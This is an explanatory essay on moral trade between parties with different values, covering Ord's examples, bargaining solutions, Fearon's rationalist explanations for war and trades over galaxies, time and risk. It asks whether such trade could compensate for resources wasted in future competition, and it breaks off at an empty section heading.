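# Moral trade between holders of different values, and whether it can make up for what competition destroys

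## What is moral trade, and what losses might it make good?

Moral trade is exchange between people that is worthwhile because their moral views differ. Some writers on the long-run future hope that, if many parties with different values come to share control over the resources of space, moral trade could give each of them much of what it wants, perhaps enough to make up for whatever they waste in competing with one another.

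The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He eats meat because it is a little more convenient, and he does not think animals count morally. Victoria offers to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul will become a vegetarian, and he accepts. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and they trust each other enough to check on it only by asking once a year.

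Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year to relieve it, but she would not have given 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. Paul would not have given up meat for the sake of animals. Under the deal, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor by changing his diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Each makes a small sacrifice that the other values highly.

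Ord defines moral trade as trade "that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." This excludes some exchanges that do moral good. If one charity gives another a car in return for a new website, both sets of directors may think the world better for it, but the swap depends on the charities' needs and would work just as well if the directors agreed about everything. The definition also includes some differences that are easy to overlook. Two people may both believe that everyone should put family first, but they have different families to put first, and Ord counts that as a difference they can trade on.

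Moral trade is pure when both parties regard the result as morally better, and mixed otherwise. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, even though she gives up some money and he gives up some convenience. If Victoria instead paid a stranger to stop eating meat, and the stranger agreed only for the money, the trade would be mixed.

Economic theory puts everything a person prefers, selfish or moral, into a single set of preferences, so a deal like Victoria and Paul's already fits the standard definition of trade. Ord observes that economists nevertheless pay little attention to moral preferences, and that a paper on moral trade would surprise them. There are also few moral trades to study. People trade constantly because their tastes and needs differ, but hardly ever because their moral views do, and almost no markets or other institutions exist to help them make moral trades.

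### Defaults, improvements and two shapes of value

Whether a deal is worth making depends on what would happen without it, which is called the default. For Victoria and Paul, the default is that he keeps eating meat and she keeps giving about $100 a year to the poor.

Ord plots the things the parties could do, separately or together, as points on a graph. One axis shows how good an option is by the first party's moral view, and the other shows how good it is by the second's. One of the points is the default. A move from one point to another is a Pareto improvement if it is better by at least one party's values and worse by neither's. Victoria and Paul's deal is a Pareto improvement on their default because it is better by both their values. An option is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is available. Some Pareto-optimal options are still worse than the default for one party,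 and a party that is free to refuse them will. Voluntary trade can therefore reach only the options that both parties prefer to their default, and a party with a good default can hold out for more than a party with a bad one.

The graph ranks options but doesn't show how much a party gains from having more. This matters a good deal when the stakes are large, and there are two opposite extremes in how value can increase with quantity.

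Values are linear if twice the resources always bring twice the value. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and who thinks a second galaxy full of them is worth exactly as much as the first, has linear values. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. Someone who wants humanity to flourish in the Milky Way and has no strong feelings about other galaxies has satiable values. In symbols, a linear party with resources x gets value proportional to x, while a simple satiable party gets value equal to x up to some threshold T and nothing from resources beyond it. Many ordinary wants lie between the two. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, a party needs four times as much to be twice as well off, but never reaches a ceiling.

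A satiable party and a linear party make good trading partners. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-run future, gives an example in which most of society wants a recognisable human utopia and a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. Two linear parties find it harder to agree on a trade, because each has a use for every galaxy.

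It is an open question whether the people who decide will mostly have satiable or linear wants. Most people today do not have strong wishes about distant galaxies. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that very rich people soon satisfy their satiable wants, and then spend mostly on any linear wants they have, even weak ones. So a person who looks satiable at today's level of wealth can still act on linear wants when dividing up galaxies.

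### How competition destroys value

A power holder here is a person or group with some control over how a large share of future resources is used. When power holders want different things, they may use some of their resources to compete with one another. Competitive loss consists of the resources that they use up in fighting, arming or racing and that no party gets to enjoy.

Arming is the easiest of these to quantify. World military spending came to $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world economic output, the highest share since 2009, according to *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Ukraine, which is at war, spent 40 percent of its output on its military. These figures are only a rough guide to competitive loss, because some of the spending prevents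 greater losses by deterring attacks, and the figures leave out what wars themselves destroy.

Fighting could go on for a very long time without settling anything. In a draft on whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several would be safer for humanity on balance. They make an exception for persistent conflict, such as long, ineffectual warfare between the systems, in which people could die as bystanders.

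The most resources are at stake in space, where the worry is that haste will waste them. The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so it belongs to whoever lands first. After enough generations, the settlers at the front are the ones who put everything into moving on quickly. Hanson calculated that at the leading edge each settled star sends out a great many probes, of which on average one survives to found a new colony, so a star's worth of resources goes into keeping pace.

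How far this applies depends on how settlement works. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to favour the fastest. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that a civilisation could instead launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. This would take few generations and leave much less room for such selection. Settlement would then need few resources, and almost anything rivals used beyond the minimum, merely to arrive before each other, would be competitive loss. In his analysis, rivals still have reasons to exceed the minimum. A weaker group can give up most of its targets and send fewer, faster probes to the rest. A stronger group that anticipates this can do the same and still win the contested targets, but only by leaving some of its own for later. When both sides reach the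 greatest speed their probes can survive, they may start launching probes that will probably fail.

### The argument in steps

Against these losses stand the gains from moral trade. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* weighs the two together: a larger and more varied set of power holders has more opportunities to trade, and is also more likely to fall into conflict or to include someone who starts a wasteful space race. The hopeful view of that balance comes down to this argument:

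1. Several power holders with different values share control of future resources.
2. They compete, and the competition uses up part of those resources.
3. Because their values differ, some deals are better for all of them than the default.
4. By making those deals, they raise the value that each of them gets from the resources that remain.
5. If the rise is large enough, each ends up with at least as much value, by its own standards, as its full share would have brought with no competition and no trade.

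The variety of values in step 1 allows the trade in step 3 but is also a source of the rivalry in step 2, so a world with a single ruler would avoid the competitive loss but also forgo the trade. Step 3 needs more than disagreement. In the 2025 essay, Forethought doubts that linear parties will find much to trade if each has its own very particular idea of the best use of matter, since no compromise would then give either of them much more than it could get by keeping its own share. Step 4 assumes that the parties will keep their promises. Step 5 depends on the share lost and the size of the gain, which nobody can yet measure.

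How much is lost also depends on a party's values. If a race burns a fifth of all galaxies, a party that values resources linearly loses a fifth of the value it could have had. A party that cares only about the Milky Way may lose nothing, provided the Milky Way survives. Trade therefore has no single amount of lost value to make up for.

### Preventing a loss and compensating for it

The statement that trade makes up for competition can mean two things. One is that the parties will make a deal instead of competing, so the waste never happens. The other is that the waste happens, but trade afterwards makes what is left worth more.

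A second example from Ord illustrates the first claim. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. A bystander points out that the two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Their deal saves money that the contest would have wasted. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes the same point about two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. If they split the harem equally, each gets as many cows as he could expect from a fight, and neither gets hurt. Victoria and Paul, by contrast, were never working against each other, so their deal averts no contest and only makes her money and his diet do more good.

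An invented example shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose two linear power holders could each have 100 star systems, but a race between them would destroy 20 of each one's systems. If they call off the race and don't trade, each keeps 100 systems, worth 100 units by its own values. If they race first and trade afterwards, each has 80 systems left. Suppose trade then raises the value of each system from 1 unit to 1.5. Each party ends up with 120 units, more than the 100 it would have had with neither race nor trade, so trade has made good the loss in the sense of step 5.

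Trade can leave the parties better off than a peaceful pair who never trade, but it does not bring back the systems they burned. Had they called off the race and then traded on the same terms, each would have had 150 units. Each party therefore loses 30 units by racing, rather than the 20 it would lose without trade, because the burned systems could have added to the gains from trade. The better the parties are at trading, the more they lose by racing first.

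The two claims also differ in when the deal has to happen. An agreement to prevent a race must come before it starts. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up the reachable universe is before the first probes leave. Trade that only compensates for losses from the race can wait until it is over.

This raises a difficulty for anyone who relies on compensation. Forethought is optimistic about trade partly because superintelligent AI could make contracts that no party can break. But parties with such contracts could use them to call off the race, leaving little loss to make good. The second claim matters only if something stops the parties from agreeing early but lets them agree later. Perhaps the race begins before reliable contracts exist, or perhaps contracts hold in settled regions but fail at the frontier, where, as Hanson remarks, it is hard to enforce property rights against probes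 moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

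## Why would rivals bargain instead of fighting for everything?

Tomasik argues for compromise by imagining two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats.

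Tomasik imagines a contest between ecologists and animal welfarists in which total victory scores 100 and defeat scores 0. If the sides are evenly matched, each can expect an average of 50 from competing. Suppose they agree instead to remove about 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. The welfarists would keep some animals of every species and offer to replace others with lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as victory. Each side would then get about 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or 0.

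The ten extra points arise because each side minds some losses much more than others. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species, or about large and majestic animals, than about the number of termites, so they lose little from their first concessions and more from later ones. If A is the welfarists' value and D is the ecologists', the best available arrangements form a curve on a graph that bulges outward. Tomasik illustrates this with the formula D = 100 − A²/100, where raising A from 0 to 20 lowers D by 4 points and raising A from 80 to 100 lowers D by 36.

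If the two sides race, their expected values add up to 100 whatever the odds, so they lie on a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0). The curve is above this line except at its ends, so unless one side is certain to win, some arrangement on the curve is better for both than racing. At even odds, racing gives each side an expected value of 50, while an equal split on the curve gives each about 62. The formula is only an illustration, and the curve would flatten into the line if the two sides wanted exact opposites.

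### Dividing the gain when one side is stronger

If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent, the default is (20, 80), with the welfarists' value first. Both sides do at least as well as the default anywhere on the curve between (20, 96), where the ecologists take the whole gain, and (44.7, 80), where the welfarists do. Within that range, one side can do better only if the other does worse.

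The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a point: take each side's gain over its default, multiply the two gains, and pick the point where the product is largest. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule avoids both ends of the range. Here the product is

(A − 20)(D − 80) = (A − 20)(20 − A²/100).

It is largest where its slope is zero:

20 + 2A/5 − 3A²/100 = 0, or 3A² − 40A − 2000 = 0.

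The positive solution is A = (40 + 160)/6, or about 33.3, which makes D about 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 points over their default and the ecologists 8.9. Tomasik searches a table of values instead of solving the equation and gets roughly (34, 88).

At the agreement that maximizes the product, giving the welfarists one more point would raise their gain by about 7.5 percent and cut the ecologists' gain by the same percentage. Anywhere else in the range, a small move in one direction along the curve would help one side by a larger percentage than it hurt the other.

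Real bargainers may not settle on that division. Tomasik observes that if either side firmly demands a share anywhere in the range, the other can only accept what is left or reject the deal. Many divisions are therefore stable once both sides expect them, but two sides that hold out for different divisions can still end up racing.

### When the fight destroys part of the prize

So far we have assumed that the race only decides who gets the prize. If it also causes competitive loss, both sides expect less without a deal and have more reason to settle. Goldstein uses a simple model of this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Two sides contest a pot of size 1, the first wins with probability p, and fighting destroys a share d of the pot. War is worth p(1 − d) to the first side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. At even odds, with a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting.

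If the first side would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything except the fraction d that the war destroys, then the first side will accept any share above p(1 − d). The second side will let the first have any share below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between those limits is d, so the more a war would destroy, the wider the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

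The same thing happens in Tomasik's race. Suppose fighting does so much damage that winning is worth only 80. With 20/80 odds, the two sides' expected payoffs from fighting fall to 16 and 64.

| Race | Default (A, D) | Range of A that suits both | Nash agreement (A, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, nothing destroyed | (50, 50) | 50 to 70.7 | (60.8, 63.1) |
| 20/80 odds, nothing destroyed | (20, 80) | 20 to 44.7 | (33.3, 88.9) |
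| 20/80 odds, a fifth of victory's value destroyed | (16, 64) | 16 to 60 | (40.4, 83.7) |

The prospect of a destructive fight improves the deal for the weaker side, the welfarists. Such a fight would lower their default by only 4 points but the ecologists' by 16, so the ecologists concede more to avoid it. If most of the damage would fall on the welfarists instead, the agreement would move against them.

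### How attitudes to risk create or remove the gain

A bargain also replaces a gamble with a certain outcome, which matters to a risk-averse party, one that would rather have half the prize for sure than an even chance of all or nothing. Suppose a party's value grows with the square root of its resources, and controlling everything is worth 100 to it. An even chance of controlling everything is then worth 50, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the resources. If its rival's value grows in the same way, both prefer any split that gives each more than a quarter to an even fight, even one that destroys nothing. An equal split is worth about 71 to each.

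Tomasik compares the gain from bargaining to insurance. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself needs almost none of the universe, but if she fights for all of it she will probably get nothing. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance of beating a rival with linear values, and they agree that she will take a thousandth of the resources and leave the rest to the rival. If that is enough for her copy, her expected value rises from 1 to 100 percent of its maximum, and the rival's rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. The rival does not mind risk, and it profits by taking on hers, as an insurance company would. Tomasik suggests that many such egoists could bargain as a group, to avoid the work of negotiating a separate deal for each.

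Two parties with incompatible goals gain nothing from swapping a gamble for a guaranteed share if their values are linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. The paperclip maximiser values a guaranteed two thirds of all resources the same as a two-thirds chance of getting everything, and the staple maximiser is equally indifferent between a guaranteed third and a one-third chance of everything. Unless some resources suit one of them better than the other, all that risk-neutral parties like these can gain from a deal is what fighting would have destroyed. Bargaining can therefore prevent losses from competition between them, but it can't make up for losses that have already happened.

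A party with increasing returns can prefer fighting for everything to taking a guaranteed half. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, an even chance of getting it is worth M²/2 to this agent, and a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. The agent would therefore fight unless fighting would destroy more than about 29 percent of the matter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

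Even so, this agent likes the gamble, and it can gamble without a war. Two such agents could draw lots for the whole universe, at the odds they would have had in battle, and avoid the losses from fighting. But this only works if the loser gives up everything peacefully.

### Power sets the shares

The welfarists get 33 points in the 80/20 race and 61 in the even one, though their cause has the same merit in both. Tomasik accepts that bargains like these weight each party by its power, or in his words, "might makes right". He considers a farmer who believes in slavery and does not want anyone to change his mind. A compromise between this farmer and slavery's opponents would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because the opponents hold nearly all the power. If slaveholders held that power instead, the same rule would favour slavery.

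A division based on power also gives the parties a reason to keep competing for power. If the welfarists could raise their odds from 20 to 50 percent before the talks began, they would nearly double what they got from the Nash agreement. They would then have reason to put heavy resources into growing stronger, and the ecologists would have reason to do the same to stay ahead. Rivals who expect to settle may therefore use up resources arming for a fight that never comes. To save those resources too, they would have to settle before they armed.

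A party that expects to grow has a reason to put off bargaining. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering should not give up its claims for little in return now, since it may have much more influence later. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to accept a buyout offer. Waiting can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

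Nash's rule is one of several. Another is the Shapley value, which is meant for cases where parties can transfer value to one another without loss. Each party receives the average of what it adds to the total across every order in which the parties could join the agreement. Suppose Goldstein's pot is scaled up to 100, the weaker party has a 20% chance of winning, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot. If the weaker party joins first, it adds 16, its expected share from fighting. If it joins second, it adds 36, because the total rises from the 64 the stronger party could expect alone to the full 100. Its Shapley value is therefore 26, and Nash's rule happens to give the same answer here.

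With three or more parties, some may leave a general agreement to make a better one among themselves. Suppose three equal factions share 100 units, and any two could take everything from the third without losing anything. The Shapley value gives each faction a third, but two of them could break away and take 50 each. Every other division is also unstable, because the two factions with the smallest shares hold at most two-thirds of the units between them and could seize all 100 together. Tomasik also notes that when parties can't freely transfer value to one another, theorists have proposed several rules for dividing it among three or more, and these can lead to different divisions. Such parties might have to bargain over which rule to use.

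### Why rational rivals still fight

Because fighting is wasteful, it is odd that rivals ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives the example of two players dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon argues that an explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they did not take one of the available deals. Showing that each had something to gain from war, or that no world government stood in the way, is not enough. He finds three possible reasons: the states have private information and reason to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to a deal, or the stakes cannot be divided.

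If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But rational players with the same information should agree about the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to seem stronger or more willing to fight than it is.

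A numerical example shows how this leads to war. Two rivals with even odds are dividing 100 units, and the first makes a single demand that the second must accept or fight. Fighting would cost the first rival 10 units and the second either 10 or 30, and only the second knows which. A rival with low costs will concede up to 60 units, and one with high costs up to 80. The first rival could safely demand 60. But if it thinks high costs are 60 percent likely, demanding 80 brings it 64 on average, including the 40 it expects from a war if the second rival refuses. So it demands 80 and accepts a 40 percent chance of war. Asking the second rival about its costs would not help, since it would claim low costs either way. Fearon shows that costless announcements do not change the risk of war in this kind of bargaining. Costly acts such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but they can bring war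 closer.

Fearon finds the same pattern in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were confident they could beat Japan and refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to persuade the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere statement and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Similarly, in July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

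Rivals with no secrets from each other can still go to war if they can't commit to a deal. Suppose two rivals have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 20 units and the winner takes everything from then on. One side is growing stronger, with a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and a 90 percent chance next year. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining side and 40 to the rising side. Both would do better with a deal that gave the declining side 70 units each year, since it would get 140 in total and the rising side would get 60. But by next year the declining side will be too weak to gain anything by fighting, so the rising side will have no reason to hand over the second 70. Without it, the declining side can get at most this year's 100 units from peace, which is less than the 120 it expects from war, so it attacks now.

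Fearon's own version of this has no final year. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the damage war does to the declining side. The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the parties care about each period compared with the one before. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. So in this model a very patient party will fight to prevent almost any lasting loss of power, because no concession today can compensate it for a weaker position in every later period. This is a problem for bargains about the very long-run future, which would appeal most to patient parties.

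Promises of peace can also fail when attacking first gives a big enough advantage. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but neither can trust the other not to shoot first. Dividing a prize is also dangerous when the prize is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Star systems could be such a prize if their owners can turn them into weapons.

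Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three causes of war. A dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold at a time, led to the Franco-Prussian war. But rivals can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as really a commitment problem. A lottery would give each side the same chance of winning as a war, without the destruction, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

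### What better information and AI advisers could fix

Private information looks like the easiest of these causes to remove. If parties could prove their strength without losing anything, strong ones would do so, and rivals would take silence as a sign of weakness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think advanced AI could help by supplying information, monitoring arms agreements and avoiding some of the errors that emotion causes. But they think it could also make strength harder to judge, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and existing methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. Two states that depend on it might therefore both expect to win. Goldstein expects still more disagreement about the odds in a war between AI systems and humans, because there has never been one to learn from.

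Some secrets also lose their value when shared, as Japan's plan would have. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the same problem in arms control, where inspectors checking that a state lacks a banned weapon may learn which weapons it does have. A state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. More intelligence does not remove this motive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI agents become more capable, their incentive to keep information private will increasingly be what limits how much they share.

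A party can even be better off without an informed adviser. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that, in some games, adding an AI that can send verifiable public signals leaves one player worse off on average than having no AI. The player would do better if the AI stayed silent, but the AI cannot credibly promise this. Once it has seen the facts, it has a reason to disclose them.

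AI may be more useful for finding deals than for finding out the truth. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a refund, bad reviews and apologies. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human novice, and some had none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the novices did and suggested significantly more trade-offs. They may also have increased the parties' joint gains where the two sides' priorities differed most, though that result was only marginally significant. However, both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, and rivals in the situation Fearon describes would have a reason to lie about that.

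Commitment problems are harder for an adviser to solve. In the two-year example, the declining side attacks because of what it already knows, so more information would not help. Information helps more when one side is unsure of the other's motives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a rival that does not know whether the state would use it to violate the rival's sovereignty. If a restrained state could prove its restraint, the rival would have no reason for a preventive attack, but a state that will be tempted once it is strong cannot offer that proof.

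AI could make this kind of war more likely by shifting power quickly. Goldstein worries that AI abilities may improve in sudden jumps, and cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might let states make binding commitments. That would address the cause directly and also make it safe to draw lots for a prize that nobody can divide.

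Bargaining could fail even if each AI system served its own side faithfully, because a loyal adviser to the rising side would still recommend breaking the promise in the second year. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues more generally that aligned systems can still fail disastrously at bargaining with one another, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem for the systems to solve.

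## What can parties with different values exchange or make together?

Calling off a fight saves whatever the fight would have destroyed. To gain more from the same resources, the parties have to use them differently, and the simplest way is to swap. Tomasik imagines a race between two groups with linear values. One wants to fill the universe with flourishing simulated minds, and the other wants to fill it with paperclips. The paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon to make steel, while the mind builders need stars to power their computers. Since neither group minds risk, an even chance of winning everything is worth as much to each as holding half the planets and half the stars. Both would gain if the paperclip makers then traded some of their stars for some of the mind builders' planets.

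Suppose each group holds 100 planets and 100 stars. The paperclip makers value a planet at 3 units and a star at 1, and the mind builders value a star at 3 and a planet at 1. Without trade, each group has 400 units by its own values. If they swap all the mind builders' planets for all the paperclip makers' stars, each has 600. The gain multiplier is the value a party gets with trade divided by the value it gets from the same resources without trade. Here it is 600/400, or 1.5.

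More generally, if each group values its favourite kind of resource at *a* and the other kind at *b*, the multiplier is 2*a*/(*a* + *b*). It is 1 when the groups care equally about both kinds, and it approaches 2 as each comes to care only about its favourite. It can't pass 2, because each group starts with half of everything it values and can at most gain the other half.

The groups can gain from a swap even if both prefer stars to planets. Suppose a star is worth ten planets to the mind builders and one and a half to the paperclip makers. If the mind builders give three planets for each star, they get something they value at ten planets, and the paperclip makers get three planets for something they value at one and a half. Any rate between one and a half and ten planets per star would benefit both. They would have nothing to gain only if they valued stars and planets in the same ratio.

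### Place, time and risk

Investors today often trade because they disagree about what will happen. In its 2025 essay, Forethought expects this reason for trade to fade, because superintelligent advice would leave investors less to disagree about. People would still want different things. Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, and others may want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups may also differ in how much they care about where resources are, when they can use them, and how certain they are to get them.

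Parties that care about different places could make deals that require very little sacrifice. Suppose a majority with satiable values takes the Milky Way and a minority with linear values takes everything else. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion, so the minority loses one part in 20 billion of what it could have had. If the alternative were a race for everything that each side had an even chance of winning, the deal would raise the majority's chance of getting its utopia from 50 percent to near certainty and almost double the minority's expected value.

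Forethought suggests that the two groups might reach this arrangement even if one were much smaller than the other. The smaller group would still need to have something the majority wanted. If the majority already held the whole Milky Way and wanted nothing more, it would have no reason to give up other galaxies, even if it had no use for them. But if the minority held a thousandth of every galaxy, including the Milky Way, it could offer its share of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of everything else. This trade would increase the minority's resources almost a thousandfold. It would also leave the majority better off, though the majority might hold out for better terms.

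*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos between "mundane" values, such as friendship and weekend parties, and "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing, gives a less extreme example, in which each side cares at least a little about everything. The mundane side values all the resources near Earth at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side gets half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, both end up with a value of 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything near and the exotic side everything far, both end up with 100. Nash's bargaining rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which equalises the parties' proportional gains, both give this second division.

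The swap works only if the two sides keep wanting different places. The essay's author puts the chance of that at 45 percent. People who compete for status may come to want galaxies because their rivals have them. They may also tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and end up claiming distant resources they never wanted for themselves. The author guesses that the whole arrangement has about a 5 percent chance of coming about and lasting, but says this estimate could easily change.

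Dividing up space does not help when two parties want incompatible things in the same place. The essay mentions people who would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and people who would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Dividing space also doesn't address concerns about what happens in other people's galaxies. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who thinks the future is great as long as their own region goes well and nobody does anything repugnant elsewhere. That person needs both a region of their own and a promise about the other galaxies, which they might be able to get through trade.

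Parties can also trade across time. Suppose an impatient group values a unit of resources in a thousand years at a tenth of a unit today, and a patient group values a unit equally at either time. Each has 10 units now and will have 10 more in a thousand years, so its holdings are worth 11 to the impatient group and 20 to the patient group. If the impatient group gives up its 10 later units for 5 of the patient group's present ones, it has 15 units now, worth 15 to it, and the patient group has 5 now and 20 later, worth 25 to it. After enough deals like this, patient groups would own most resources in the far future. Forethought notes that they might gain control of those resources much faster by trading than by saving.

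The drawback is that somebody eventually has to hand the resources over. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving mundane values the first million years of the cosmos and exotic values the rest, but rejects the idea partly because someone would then come to take Earth away from people still living there. Dividing by place avoids the handover, but the parties would still be relying on promises. Forethought expects most of the bargaining to happen before people have settled much of space, so the parties would mostly be exchanging claims and options on resources that nobody had yet reached.

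Some risks will remain however advanced technology becomes. For example, it may be impossible to find out whether aliens occupy a distant galaxy without going there. Suppose a satiable party wants just one galaxy and has a claim to a remote cluster of ten, but there is a 50 percent chance that aliens occupy all of it. A linear party owns one safe galaxy nearby. If they swap, the satiable party's chance of getting what it wants rises from 50 to 100 percent, and the linear party's expected holding rises from one galaxy to five.

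In 2026, Forethought predicted that trades of this sort would leave people with linear values holding most of the resources, because they are more willing to take risky claims with a high expected return. Moral trade would then depend heavily on what these people can do for one another. They could still swap planets for stars, but if they were all patient and neutral about risk, they would gain little from exchanging nearby resources for distant ones, current resources for later ones, or safe claims for risky ones.

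### Cancelling opposed spending

Parties can also gain by agreeing to stop doing something. In Ord's example, Rebecca donates to gun-rights campaigns and Christopher donates to gun-control campaigns. They agree to stop and send their $2,000 to Oxfam instead. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) argues that Democrats and Republicans, or pro-life and pro-choice advocates, could make similar deals.

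Because Rebecca and Christopher both support Oxfam, the deal sends $2,000 to something each of them values. If Rebecca had wanted her money to go to an opera house and Christopher had wanted his to go to a hiking club, each would have had only $1,000 go to something they valued.

Donors can trade even if they don't agree that the two campaigns are equally effective. Ord considers a pair who each think their own side does twice as much with a dollar as the other side does. If each campaign gets $1,000, each donor values the result as a net $500 for their own side. Each should agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

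The same reasoning works for any degree of confidence. If a donor thinks her side is *k* times as effective as the other, and that a dollar to the shared charity is *c* times as good as a dollar to her campaign, she should accept the deal if

2*c* > 1 − 1/*k*.

With *k* = 2, this gives Ord's threshold of a quarter. With *k* = 4, the threshold rises to three eighths. Even a donor who thinks the other side's spending has no effect should agree if Oxfam is more than half as good as her own campaign, because the deal sends Oxfam two dollars for each dollar she gives up. So high confidence in one's own side rules out the deal only for people who think the shared charity is much less valuable than their campaign.

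The sums don't need to match either. If the gun-control campaign is twice as effective and Christopher plans to give it half as much as Rebecca gives hers, the two gifts still cancel out. If the campaigns are equally effective and Christopher plans to give $10,000, he and Rebecca can redirect $1,000 each to Oxfam and he can give his other $9,000 to gun control. The balance between the campaigns is then the same as it would have been without the trade, and Oxfam has $2,000.

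Finding the right ratio could be awkward. Tomasik suggests that a less effective side might insist on one for one because accepting any other ratio would mean admitting its weakness. Ord proposes an automatic market in which donors state their terms in advance. For example, a donor might offer to give up as much as $6,000, provided the other side gives up at least 80 cents for each dollar. The market would match compatible offers, but it would not match two donors who each demanded $1.20 for every dollar they gave up. Ord thinks a first version should stick to one-for-one swaps, and few people have yet tried to run those.

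Opposed spending rarely cancels out completely. Tomasik points out that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that campaigns for abortion rights, also provides many services, so a donation to a pro-life group does not undo all of its work. Rival campaigns may also leave the public better informed, or more bitterly divided. Ord expects both sides to consider these effects small compared with the value of the donation, and often to know of a charity that would do more good. His view is plausible for lobbying but less so for an organisation that mostly treats patients.

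For power holders, the equivalent is spending on weapons or on frustrating each other's plans. If two equal rivals each spend a fifth of their resources countering the other, and both stop, each has a quarter more to spend on what it actually wants. They can't gain more than they were wasting unless they put the savings into something they both value.

### When no single option suits both parties

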